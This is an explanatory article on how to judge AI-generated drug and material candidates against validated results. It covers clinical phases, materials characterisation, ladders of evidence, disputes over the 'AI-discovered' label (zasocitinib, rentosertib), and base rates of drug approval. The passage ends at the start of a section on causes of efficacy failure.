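# Telling AI-generated drug and material candidates from validated results

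## From a proposed candidate to a drug or material that works

Drug discovery is the search for substances that treat disease. Materials discovery is the search for solids with useful properties, such as a battery component that conducts lithium well. Both start from a candidate, which is any molecule, protein or material that someone proposes for testing, however little or much evidence supports it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce very large numbers of candidates. A candidate becomes a drug or a working material only through validation, meaning physical tests, in a laboratory or in people, that could have shown the claim about it false. These tests follow a fairly fixed order, and an announcement that AI has discovered something may refer to a candidate at any stage.

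### How a molecule becomes a drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved suzetrigine, a painkiller from Vertex Pharmaceuticals, on 30 January 2025. *Suzetrigine, a NaV1.8 Inhibitor as a Novel Approach for Pain Therapy* (Medhat, Kotb and Baecker, 2026) traces the drug's development and that of earlier compounds that acted on the same protein but fell short.

Work begins with a target, the biological molecule, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. Researchers need evidence that the target takes part in the disease and that altering it will help, as *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* explains. Suzetrigine targets NaV1.8, a channel that lets sodium ions into pain-sensing nerve cells and helps them fire. Mice without the channel react less to acute painful stimuli, and people with overactive versions of it are prone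 to nerve pain. The channel is also absent from the brain, heart and skeletal muscle, according to *Chasing the Wrong Door for 30 Years* (Ancuceanu, Ribigan and colleagues, 2026), so a drug that blocked only NaV1.8 should avoid sedation and heart trouble. Such evidence can still mislead. People born without a working version of a related channel, NaV1.7, feel no pain, so that channel looked like an excellent target, but selective NaV1.7 blockers have repeatedly failed in clinical trials.

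Once a target is chosen, chemists look for a hit, a candidate that meets a preset threshold in a first laboratory test. They often measure potency by the IC50, the concentration that blocks half of the target's activity, so a lower IC50 means a more potent compound. According to the review *Past, Present, and Future Perspectives on Computer-Aided Drug Design Methodologies*, hits usually work at micromolar concentrations and are not very selective, while leads, which are improved compounds, work at nanomolar concentrations, a thousand times lower. Pfizer based one of its NaV1.8 blockers on lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug that blocks sodium channels weakly and unselectively.

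Lead optimisation is the long cycle of designing a variant, making it, testing it and designing the next. Chemists have to improve several properties together: potency, selectivity, solubility, and how the body absorbs and clears the compound. Suzetrigine has an IC50 of 0.7 nanomolar and roughly 31,000-fold selectivity for NaV1.8 over other sodium channels. The blood levels that Medhat and colleagues report give a rough idea of what this potency and selectivity mean in the body. The peak concentration is 0.62 micrograms per millilitre, or about 1,300 nanomolar. Blood proteins bind about 99% of that, which leaves about 13 nanomolar free to act, or 19 times the IC50. Blocking half of the other channels' activity would take about 22,000 nanomolar, or about 1,700 times the free amount. If selectivity were only 50-fold, it would take less than three times the free amount.

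Chemists also have to make the molecule. Suzetrigine has four centres where the atoms can be arranged in two ways, so the same flat drawing could represent up to 16 compounds. Vertex's synthesis takes about ten steps, including one just to separate the right form from its mirror image.

Animal and toxicity studies then address whether the compound is safe enough to try in people, and at what dose. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, explains that US developers must submit the results to the agency with manufacturing information and trial plans, and that the agency has 30 days to respond. Rats and monkeys given repeated doses of suzetrigine above the therapeutic level showed no signs of dependence. Animals are an imperfect guide, though. Liver cells from male rats cleared the drug seven times faster than cells from females, and human cells of both sexes behaved like those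 of female rats.

Human trials come in three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to learn how much the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. In Phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to look for first evidence that it helps, though the FDA notes that these trials are too small to establish a benefit. In Phase 3, they give it to 300 to 3,000 patients to test whether it benefits a defined population, and these trials can reveal side effects too rare to appear in the earlier ones.

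Suzetrigine's Phase 2 trials enrolled 303 people after abdominoplasty (surgery to tighten the abdomen) and 274 after bunion surgery. Only the higher doses reduced pain over 48 hours significantly more than a placebo. The two randomised Phase 3 trials enrolled 1,118 and 1,073 patients after the same operations. In both, suzetrigine reduced pain more than the placebo, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of the opioid hydrocodone combined with acetaminophen.

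FDA reviewers examine all of this evidence and decide whether the company may sell the drug for a stated use. They approved suzetrigine for moderate-to-severe acute pain in adults. Ancuceanu and colleagues call the outcome a regulatory and mechanistic victory but do not regard the drug as a complete replacement for opioids. Safety follow-up in the trials lasted only about 14 days, so detecting harms that are rarer or slower to appear is left to studies after approval.

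The other NaV1.8 blockers in Medhat and colleagues' history stopped at different points.

| Compound | Company and year | Furthest stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-803467 | Abbott, 2007 | Animal studies | Poor behaviour in the body; little effect on several kinds of pain |
| PF-01247324 | Pfizer | Animal studies | Promising in rats; never entered human trials |
| PF-04531083 | Pfizer, 2008 | Phase 2 | Too little pain relief after dental surgery |
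| PF-06305591 | Pfizer, 2012 | Human trials | Results unpublished |
| VX-150 | Vertex, 2014 | Phase 2 | High doses gave only moderate relief |
| Suzetrigine | Vertex, 2021 | Approved 2025 | On sale for acute pain |

PF-04531083 had looked good on every earlier measure. It was potent, it did not affect a heart channel that often causes trouble, it relieved nerve pain in rodents about as well as an existing drug, and it proved safe in several Phase 1 studies. These measures were all proxies, which researchers can test early and cheaply in place of the outcome that matters. Here that outcome was pain relief in patients, which nobody had measured until Phase 2.

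### How a predicted crystal becomes a material

Materials follow a similar route, but no regulator marks the stages. The running example in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the solid electrolyte, the layer in a solid-state battery that carries ions between the electrodes. Suppose a computer proposes a new crystal for this layer.

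Researchers first estimate how stable the crystal is. They use density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical approximation, to calculate its energy, then compare the result with the lowest-energy combination of competing compounds made from the same elements. The difference, called the energy above the hull, indicates how strongly the crystal would tend to break down into those compounds. If the crystal is at −4.95 electronvolts per atom and the combination is at −4.98, the energy above the hull is 0.03 electronvolts per atom. A small positive value does not rule a material out. Diamond lasts even though it is less stable than graphite under everyday conditions. A value of zero does not show a chemist how to make the material. A DFT calculation takes hours, and Bisht and colleagues stress that it yields only a proxy for stability.

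The next step is synthesis. Chemists typically mix and heat ingredients and hope that the intended structure forms. One attempt can take months. Much of the necessary knowledge is never published. For instance, some published recipes for garnet-type electrolytes consistently produce unwanted compounds that the recipes don't mention, and several groups may have quietly abandoned a family of materials without reporting the failure. An AI model trained on the published literature lacks this knowledge.

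The chemists then have to identify what they made. In X-ray diffraction, they shine X-rays of a known wavelength λ on the powder and record the angles at which strong reflections appear. Bragg's law, λ = 2d sin θ, converts each angle into a distance d between layers of atoms. With a common copper X-ray source (λ = 1.54 ångströms), layers 3.00 ångströms apart give a peak at 29.8 degrees on the usual 2θ scale, and layers 3.03 ångströms apart give one at 29.5. Compounds with similar structures therefore produce similar patterns, which chemists must interpret carefully to tell them apart.

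Measuring a material's properties shows whether it does what its proposers hoped. For an electrolyte, the main property is ionic conductivity. Researchers measure the resistance R of a pellet of thickness L and area A, then calculate the conductivity as L/(RA). A pellet 1 millimetre thick with an area of 1 square centimetre and a resistance of 100 ohms has a conductivity of 1 millisiemens per centimetre. If the electrodes touch only half the surface, the true conductivity is twice that. Bisht and colleagues mention reported conductivities that reflect the geometry of the sample instead of the material.

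A good conductor may still fail in a device because it reacts with the electrodes. A material that works in one laboratory cell may also be impractical to manufacture by the tonne. The energy calculation used to select the crystal as a candidate doesn't detect either problem.

### Three ways AI proposes candidates

The oldest approach is to rank a library, a collection of molecules that already exist or that chemists know how to make. In docking, a common method, software predicts how each molecule would sit in a pocket of the target and scores the fit. Other models predict binding without working out the position. The output is a list of molecules ranked by score. Researchers need computers for this because there are too many possible molecules to test in a laboratory. *Machine Learning for RNA-Targeting Drug Design* puts the number of drug-like molecules of up to 30 atoms at between 10^20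 and 10^24. A laboratory that tested a million a day would need about 270 billion years to test even the lower number. A library of ten billion molecules contains at most one in ten billion of them.

Generative models produce structures that may not be in any library. A chemist specifies a target or a desired property, and the model outputs a new molecule, a protein sequence or an arrangement of atoms in a crystal. MatterGen, for example, generates inorganic crystals to fit a chosen property. Such systems can produce millions of candidates, as GNoME, Google DeepMind's crystal-prediction project, did. When a structure is new, there may be no known way to make it.

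A third source is the language-model agent, which uses the kind of model behind chatbots to search the literature, run code and carry out tasks in many steps. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, distinguishes these agents from specialised tools, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, and from self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin use teams of agents that propose ideas and criticise one another's. They produce written hypotheses, for instance that a certain compound might treat a certain disease, usually with reasons and a suggested experiment. Robin proposed a candidate for dry age-related macular degeneration, a cause of sight loss.

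Jedlička argues that the human role in such work can shrink to setting the objective and supervising. Bisht and colleagues are more sceptical, and point out that people still chose the problem, supplied the data and defined success in the best-known cases. They also gave hypothesis-generation tasks to 12 leading models from four providers and found that their answers converged on similar ideas. If that holds generally, agreement among several AI systems is weak evidence for a hypothesis, because their answers are not independent.

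Whether AI produces a score, a structure or a hypothesis, the candidate is still at or near the start of the route to a working drug or material. In Science Friday's *AI Was Supposed To Discover New Drugs. Where Are They?* (2025), Peter Coveney, a computational chemist at University College London, says that AI searches huge libraries well, but that this is only the first step towards a drug. He says well under a tenth of attempts to design a drug reach the market.

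### Why mathematics is different

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Matrices are square grids of numbers, and the exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two of them grows with their size. Doubling the size multiplies the work by 8 with the schoolbook method, but by about 4.8 with an exponent of 9/4. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

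Nobody has to rely on reading the 111-page manuscript to confirm the exponent, because OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms. By 5 December, 11 days after the release, outsiders had rebuilt the more than 250,000 lines of code and two independent checkers had accepted the proof, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). Translation into Lean can also be quick. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that formalising and checking its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow took 17 hours in total.

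After a Lean check, people must still check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers. Of roughly 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. Maier notes that the formal version of the matrix result covers calculations that add, subtract and multiply, while the manuscript also allows division. A competent reader can usually tell from the text what the computer proved.

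No one can check a molecule in this way. A theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians have written down in full, but a drug's effect depends on a human body that biologists only partly understand. Computer models of binding or stability are approximations, and only experiments reveal their errors. Experiments are also less conclusive than proofs. A proof that passes the kernel holds in every case it covers, while suzetrigine's Phase 3 trials support a conclusion about average pain over two days after two kinds of surgery.

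AI has therefore reduced the work of proposing candidates far more than the work of testing them. Suzetrigine's two randomised Phase 3 trials needed 2,191 patients in total, so trials of that size for a thousand candidates would need about 2.2 million. A materials laboratory that ran ten month-long syntheses at a time would complete 120 a year and need more than 8,000 years for a list of a million crystals. Very few proposed candidates will ever undergo a physical test, so much of an AI system's practical value depends on how well it picks those few.

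## Establishing what a discovery claim says

Takeda, a Japanese drug company, announced in December 2025 that its psoriasis pill zasocitinib had succeeded in two Phase 3 trials. Reuters reported the news under the headline *Takeda's AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies* (Ananthan, 2025). The headline combines a claim about a drug with a claim about AI, but the trials tested only the claim about the drug. Readers can spot such gaps by restating a headline as a claim that a physical test could have disproved.

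### Turning a headline into a testable claim

Five questions are usually enough. For the Reuters story, the answers are as follows.

1. What did the researchers make? They made a pill, which patients took. In other announcements the product may be only a structure in a computer file.
2. What did they measure? They measured the share of patients with clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks.
3. What did they compare it with? They used a placebo and Otezla, an older pill from Amgen.
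4. Who did the work? Takeda sponsored the trials and announced the results, and it expects the drug to earn $3 billion to $6 billion a year at its peak.
5. Did the prediction come first? Sponsors of Phase 3 trials name their main measure in advance, so Takeda could not choose a more flattering one afterwards.

The restated claim is that zasocitinib cleared or nearly cleared the skin of about 70% of patients in 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. It leaves out AI because these trials didn't compare a drug designed with AI to one designed without it. When zasocitinib beat Sotyktu, a rival from Bristol Myers Squibb, in June 2026, headlines reported the result both with the AI label, as in BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*, and without it, as in Gardner's (2026) *Takeda’s $4B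 TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*.

A claimed improvement applies only to the methods it was compared with. Chai Discovery reported that 16% of the antibodies its software designed from scratch were hits, which it called 100 times better than earlier computational methods, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). That implies a hit rate of about 0.16% for the earlier methods. The comparison does not show whether the new software beats immunising animals, an established way to find antibodies.

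The order of prediction and test matters because a model can always fit results that its makers have already seen. *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor*, from the software company Schrödinger, describes an early stage of the zasocitinib project in which the prediction came first. The company scored 4,000 proposed molecules by simulation, and chemists then made 46 of them. Nine of the 46 (20%) met the project's criteria in the laboratory. Schrödinger gives no pass rate for molecules that scored badly. Choosing by score improved the odds fourfold if 5% of those would also have passed, but made no difference if 20% would have.

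### A ladder of evidence for drugs

Once a claim is clear, the next step is to find how far up the following ladder its evidence goes.

| Rung | Evidence | Errors it rules out | Errors it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | A model's score or a simulation | Only conflicts with the model's own assumptions | The molecule may not bind, or chemists may be unable to make it |
| Binds | Measured binding strength, or an X-ray structure of the molecule on its target | The molecule misses the target | It may bind without any effect, or bind other proteins too |
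| Acts in cells | A change in treated cells but not in untreated ones | It cannot enter cells, or binding does nothing | The body may clear it before it works |
| Acts in animals | Improvement over untreated animals | In that species, it breaks down too fast or misses the diseased tissue | The human disease may differ |
| Tolerated by people | Phase 1 trial | It causes common, early harm at the doses tested | It may not help, and harm may be rare or slow |
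| Benefits patients | Randomised trial against a placebo or another drug | Patients would have improved just as much without it | Chance or an unusual group of patients may explain the result |
| Replicated | Another trial or laboratory finds the same | Chance or one team's methods explain the result | Long-term use may cause harm, and other patients may respond differently |

Announcements about AI often report only that a molecule binds a target. Such a molecule is called a ligand, and few ligands become drugs. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, notes that public databases hold more than a million biologically active ligands, while marketed drugs number in the thousands. Binding is only one of the properties that chemists must get right in lead optimisation.

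Replication is the top rung, but it is useful on every rung. Shaywitz points out that the same experiment, with the same cells and concentration, can give a different result in another laboratory because details that seem incidental matter.

A claim about AI needs evidence from the lower rungs even when the result is near the top. A drug could benefit patients by acting on a protein other than the one the software selected. The trial would still show that the drug works, but showing that it works for the predicted reason would require evidence from the "binds" and "acts in cells" rungs.

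### A ladder of evidence for materials

The materials ladder has more rungs concerned with identity, because a synthesis may yield something other than the intended compound.

| Rung | Evidence | Errors it rules out | Errors it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated stable | Energy at or near the hull | The crystal should break down into known compounds, as far as DFT can tell | The list of competing compounds may be incomplete, and no recipe may exist |
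| Synthesised | A solid product from a recipe | The ingredients do not react | The product may be a different compound or a mixture |
| Identified | Diffraction and composition data that fit the predicted structure better than its rivals | The chemists made something else | Similar structures may fit almost as well |
| New | A search of databases and older papers | Someone has already reported it | The earlier report may use another name or describe the atoms differently |
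| Has the property | A measurement on the identified sample | The calculated property is badly wrong | Impurities or the sample's shape may distort the measurement |
| Works in a device | Repeated use next to the other components | It reacts with its neighbours or degrades quickly | It may cost too much or resist large-scale manufacture |

Leaving one claim unverified can undermine the claims that depend on it. If a powder conducts lithium well but contains two compounds, the measurement does not show which one conducts it. Chemists who disputed the results of the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, questioned whether its products had been correctly identified and were new.

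### Why "AI-discovered" has no agreed meaning

AI software can contribute to a drug at several points, and it contributed at two for rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine's PandaOmics software ranked a protein called TNIK first among the possible targets of its type, and its Chemistry42 software ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose molecules. *An AI-Designed Drug Enters Phase III*, by the law firm Steptoe, lists important choices that people made. They chose which pocket on the protein to target, restricted the shapes the software could return, and picked which candidates to make and test.

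In its press release, Insilico credits AI with both the drug's target and its chemical structure, but its two patents on the drug name only human inventors. A US court held in 2022 that only people can be inventors, so a patent application has to emphasise what people contributed, while a press release does not. Neither document is a neutral measure of how much the software contributed.

Repurposing is a different kind of contribution. *The expanding role of artificial intelligence in personalised medicine* reports that BenevolentAI searched papers and trial data during the COVID-19 pandemic and identified baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a possible treatment, and that trials confirmed the benefit. The new use came from software, but the molecule and the evidence that people tolerate it already existed. AI can also match patients to trials or tailor their treatment. *AI is not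 yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes a Phase 3 cancer trial by Merck and Moderna in which AI chooses tumour targets for each patient.

Companies apply the AI label to many different cases. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that it covers both drugs for which AI only helped find the starting compound and drugs for which AI drove the whole process. A much-cited survey by Jayatunga and colleagues included new molecules, vaccines, repurposed drugs and any compound aimed at a target that AI had found, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*.

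Whether AI has produced an approved drug can depend on how "discovery" is defined. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, states that by October 2026 the FDA had approved no drug that AI discovered or designed. FMAI Hub's *AI-Developed Drugs* reports that BXCL501, a new form of an old sedative, had already reached the market through AI-assisted repurposing. Both statements can be true if repurposing does not count as discovery. The FDA is unlikely to settle the definition, since its 2025 draft guidance on AI does not cover early discovery.

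Which test is relevant also depends on what the software contributed. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase 1 mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as safety, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. A Phase 2 success is therefore good evidence for the software if it chose the target. If it only designed the molecule, much of the credit belongs to whoever established that the target mattered.

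### How Nimbus found zasocitinib

Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays inflammatory signals. Nimbus Therapeutics, which Schrödinger co-founded, picked this target in 2011. Nimbus looked for targets that already had genetic or clinical support, according to *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, an article in Schrödinger's own magazine, Extrapolations. The chemical difficulty was blocking TYK2 without also blocking three enzymes that closely resemble it, JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3. Drugs that block those enzymes can cause heart problems and blood clots.

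Nimbus and Schrödinger began working together in 2016 on TYK2's active site, called JH1, which is nearly identical in all four enzymes. The 46 molecules described above came from this effort. The work produced a candidate that was highly selective against JAK2 but only moderately so against JAK1 and JAK3. Scientists at Bristol Myers Squibb then published evidence that a drug could block TYK2 selectively through a separate regulatory site, JH2, and Nimbus and Schrödinger switched to that site.

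The team used docking software to screen 2.4 million purchasable compounds against JH2 and found three families of hits. The team developed one family because its core resembled one that Bristol Myers Squibb had published. Within three months, it had several types of molecule that bound at picomolar concentrations, a thousand times lower than nanomolar. It named zasocitinib its development candidate within two years of the switch.

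The main tool was free energy perturbation, a simulation that estimates how a change to a molecule alters the strength of its binding. The software gradually turns molecule A into molecule B, once inside the protein and once in water, and calculates the energy change ΔG each time. The effect on binding is

ΔΔG = ΔG(protein) − ΔG(water),

and B binds exp(−ΔΔG/RT) times as tightly as A, where RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. If the change costs 3.0 kilocalories per mole in the protein and 4.4 in water, ΔΔG is −1.4 and B binds about 11 times as tightly. An error of just 1 kilocalorie per mole would alter that estimate more than fivefold. Chemists can repeat the calculation for JAK1 to predict selectivity. Schrödinger says the team assessed more than 13,000 compounds this way, which would have taken over five years in a laboratory.

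Physical tests supported the design. RCSB PDB's *Crystal structure of the TYK2 pseudokinase domain in complex with TAK-279* shows zasocitinib bound to JH2 in an X-ray structure. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, Takeda's programme leader Graham Heap says the drug bound TYK2 1.7 million times more strongly than JAK1 in laboratory tests, compared with 87 times for Sotyktu. Heap adds that such tests do not necessarily show what happens in the body.

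Heap describes the design as AI-assisted, because software let the chemists consider far more compounds than they could have made. Some scientific authors go further. The review *Advancing therapeutic frontiers*, for example, calls zasocitinib "AI-designed". The strongest argument for that label is that the team relied on predictions to choose most of the molecules it would make.

Nimbus's research president, Peter Tummino, declined to call zasocitinib the "first AI-approved drug" when speaking to the trade publication PharmaVoice, as AIAIAI.FYI reports. Nimbus had identified the compound in 2020. IntuitionLabs objects that the team used physics-based simulation on a target that others had already validated. Schrödinger's two accounts of the project do not mention AI or machine learning. Schrödinger's chief executive, Ramy Farid, says in Hunterbrook Media's *Schrödinger* that there was a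 period when "I wouldn't use the words ML and AI" because he was annoyed at the hype.

Part of this disagreement is about whether simulation is AI. Free energy perturbation calculates forces between atoms from physical equations, whereas machine learning finds patterns in examples. But the FDA's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions for objectives set by people, which includes the simulation. PharmaVoice reports that Nimbus combined the simulation with machine learning, but the published accounts do not show how much the machine learning contributed.

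Calling zasocitinib "AI-discovered" also gives the software too much credit. The software, whatever one calls it, did not find the target, and Bristol Myers Squibb's research supplied both the site and a model for the core. "AI-linked drug" is a safer label because it means only that AI software had a documented part in choosing the target or designing the molecule. Zasocitinib meets that definition if the PharmaVoice report is right.

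### Restating four announcements

Insilico's rentosertib entered Phase 3 in September 2026 as an "AI-designed" drug, meaning that software proposed the molecule and people selected it. A 71-patient trial had given a first sign of benefit, and researchers have now begun comparing the drug with a placebo in about 320 patients. The evidence so far goes beyond "tolerated by people" but does not yet establish "benefits patients".

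Drug Target Review reported in 2026 that an AI platform called CAMPER had designed an antimicrobial, WP-CAMPER1. Restated as a test result, the claim is that a chain of 12 amino acids killed *Staphylococcus* bacteria in preclinical tests. This is evidence for "acts in cells", but not yet evidence about effects in patients.

Google DeepMind announced in 2023 that GNoME had discovered 2.2 million new crystals. More precisely, GNoME had proposed 2.2 million structures, and calculations suggested that about 380,000 of them were the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736, but for nearly all the others, the only evidence of stability was the calculations.

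Microsoft announced in 2025 that MatterGen had designed a novel material, which a laboratory in Shenzhen then made. The material is an oxide of tantalum and chromium with a measured stiffness of 169 gigapascals, against a design target of 200. That measurement is evidence that the material has the claimed property, but the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt has argued that the material is not new, because other chemists reported the same compound in 1972.

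## Finding the failure rate to expect for drug candidates

Rentosertib has entered Phase 3, and about half of the drugs that get this far reach the market. This is a base rate, the share of comparable candidates that succeed, and a reader can start from it before weighing the evidence specific to rentosertib. For drugs entering Phase 1, most recent estimates are below 10%, but published figures range from under 7% to over 20%, so a company can make the same record look good or bad by choosing which figure to compare it with.

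### Multiplying the phase rates

The usual method is to find the share of programmes that pass each stage and multiply the shares. A programme is one drug under development for one disease. In 2021 the trade group BIO and the data company Citeline published rates for 2011 to 2020, based on 9,704 programmes. Of the programmes in Phase 1, 52.0% went on to Phase 2. The later rates were 28.9% for Phase 2, 57.8% for Phase 3 and 90.6% for the regulator's review. The chance of getting from Phase 1 to approval was therefore

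0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.079, or 7.9%.

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) repeats the calculation for 2014 to 2023 with 10,954 programmes from the same database, and gets 6.7%. The table also gives the chance of approval for a programme that has already reached a later stage, found by multiplying only the success rates for the remaining stages.

| Stage | Programmes entering, per 1,000 starters (2011–2020) | Pass rate (2011–2020) | Chance of approval from here (2011–2020) | Pass rate (2014–2023) | Chance of approval from here (2014–2023) |
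|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 1,000 | 52.0% | 7.9% | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| Phase 2 | 520 | 28.9% | 15.1% | 28.0% | 14.1% |
| Phase 3 | 150 | 57.8% | 52.4% | 55.0% | 50.5% |
| Regulator's review | 87 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 91.8% | 91.8% |

At 2011–2020 success rates, about 79 of every 1,000 drug candidates that started Phase 1 would reach the market. Passing Phase 1 or Phase 2 means only that the company started the next phase, which is partly a business decision. A safe and promising drug therefore counts as a failure if its owner runs out of money.

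Phase 2 has the most room for improvement. If every drug passed Phase 1 and the later rates stayed at their 2014–2023 levels, the overall success rate would rise from 6.7% to 14.1%. If every drug passed Phase 2 instead, it would rise to 23.9%. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) gives a Phase 1 rate of 75% for a small group of AI-enabled programmes, which would raise the overall rate to only 10.6% if nothing else changed.

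Estimates from this database have fallen from 10.4% in a 2014 article to 9.6% in 2016, 7.9% in 2021 and 6.7% in 2024. Most of the change is in Phase 1, where the pass rate dropped from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023. Chancellor attributes this drop to companies now often enrolling patients in Phase 1 and looking for early signs of benefit, so they drop weak drugs sooner. That would be good practice, but it should also have raised the pass rates in Phases 2 and 3, which also fell.

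The growing share of cancer drugs, which have only a 4.7% chance of approval, probably explains little of the fall, although Chancellor cites it as another cause. If cancer makes up about 40% of programmes, the others must average about 8% to give 6.7% overall. Raising cancer's share by ten percentage points would lower the overall rate by only about 0.3 points, but the rate has fallen by 3.7 points. Other possible reasons are harder targets and stronger competition from drugs already on sale. The decline may have paused, since Roland reports that industry-wide success rates in IQVIA's 2026 review were unchanged from the year before.

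Clinical failure rates have been high since at least the 1960s. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collected 60 estimates of clinical failure from 25 publications. The average was 89.7% in the 1960s, 79.5% in the 1980s and 90.8% in the 2010s. Many of the estimates overlap, and the early ones often rest on fewer than 300 drugs, so the dip in the 1980s may not be real.

### Why other estimates are higher

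Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, found that 13.8% of programmes get from Phase 1 to approval. Their data cover 21,143 compounds and 185,994 trials between January 2000 and October 2015. The figure is high mainly because of how they count, since BIO's method gives 6.9% on the same data.

The two methods differ in how they treat missing records. Suppose 100 drugs enter Phase 1, 50 go on to Phase 2, 20 go on to Phase 3, and regulators approve 10. The true success rate is 10%. Suppose also that the database has no Phase 2 record for 8 of the 20 drugs that reached Phase 3. An analyst who counts phase by phase sees 42 of 100 drugs enter Phase 2, 12 of those 42 enter Phase 3, and 10 of the 20 in Phase 3 win approval. Multiplying these rates gives 0.42 × 0.286 × 0.50, or 6%. Wong and colleagues instead trace each drug's path. If a drug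 has Phase 1 and Phase 3 trials on record, they assume it also passed Phase 2, so in this example they would get the correct 10%.

Tracing paths can also overstate success. It fills in a missing trial only when the drug advanced beyond it, so it misses drugs that failed in an unrecorded Phase 1 trial. Wong and colleagues used company press releases and analysts' reports as well as trial registers to find such failures, but they probably missed some.

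The paper's overall success rate of 13.8% is safer to use than any of its phase rates. The phase rates for the path method multiply to about 23%, partly because a drug that has passed Phase 1 and is still in Phase 2 counts towards the Phase 1 rate but not the overall rate. The Phase 2 rate of 58.3% also looks too high, because the rates for individual disease areas average about 50%. For the phase-by-phase method, the phase rates multiply to 8.7%, but the paper gives an overall rate of 6.9%.

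Whether a success rate counts drugs or programmes matters almost as much as the method used to calculate it. Companies often test one drug against several diseases, and each disease counts as a separate programme. If a drug fails in four cancers and wins approval for a fifth, its success rate is 20% per programme but 100% per drug. When Wong and colleagues count only each drug's lead indication, the main disease it is meant to treat, the overall rate rises from 13.8% to 21.6%. For cancer it more than triples, from 3.4% to 11.4%. The share of a company's drugs that succeeded is therefore not comparable with a rate per programme.

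Rates also vary by period and by disease. In the same data, the rate for cancer fell to 1.7% in 2012 and reached 8.3% in 2015. Across the whole period, cancer had the lowest rate of any disease area, and vaccines for infectious diseases had the highest, at 33.4%. In Chancellor's more recent figures, blood diseases have the highest rate, at 19.1%, and respiratory diseases have the lowest, at 4.5%.

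A drug can fit more than one disease area. Zasocitinib treats psoriasis, a skin disease that involves the immune system. Chancellor gives a 17.0% chance of approval for dermatology and 9.3% for autoimmune and immunological diseases. Using both rates shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice. For most new drugs entering Phase 1, a reasonable starting point is 7% to 8% per programme, adjusted for the disease. Repeating the estimate with 14% shows how much the counting method matters.

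### What companies report when a drug fails

*Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) covers 640 new treatments that entered pivotal trials, the large trials meant to support approval, between 1998 and 2008. By 2015, 344 of them (54%) had failed. The FDA had approved 230, and regulators elsewhere had approved another 66. Of the 344 failures, 195 (57%) were for lack of efficacy, 59 (17%) for safety and 74 (22%) for commercial reasons, with no reason on record for the rest. About 30% of the 640 treatments therefore failed because they did not help patients enough.

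An analysis by Arrowsmith (2011) attributed 51% of Phase 2 failures to lack of efficacy, according to the newsletter Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*. For Phase 3 failures between 2007 and 2010, the shares were 66% for lack of efficacy, 21% for safety and 7% for commercial reasons. Safety accounts for a larger share of failures if the count starts earlier. *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AstraZeneca's projects that started counting when the company nominated a molecule for development, and found that safety problems caused more than half of all terminations.

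Pharmacokinetics, meaning how the body absorbs, distributes and clears a drug, used to be a leading cause of failure. Kola and Landis (2004) reported that it accounted for about 40% of failures in 1991 but 10% or less by 2000. Deep Phenotype attributes the drop to early laboratory screening for these properties. This drop is one of the clearest technical successes in drug development, but it did not visibly raise the share of drugs that reached patients.

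Suppose 90 of every 100 drugs fail, 36 of them (40%) because of pharmacokinetics and 54 for other reasons. If better screening cut the 36 to 6 and the other 54 stayed the same, 60 drugs would fail, 10% of them because of pharmacokinetics, and the success rate would rise from 10% to 40%. In fact, the average failure rate in Filipova and colleagues' collection rose from 88.1% in the 1990s to 90.7% in the 2000s. Most of the drugs that no longer failed because of pharmacokinetics must have failed for some other reason. The same could happen to AI-designed molecules that have better properties but act on targets that are no better than before.

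### Three causes of an efficacy failure

"Lack of efficacy" describes a result, usually that patients on the drug did not do sufficiently better than patients on a placebo. Deep Phenotype separates three causes of that result.

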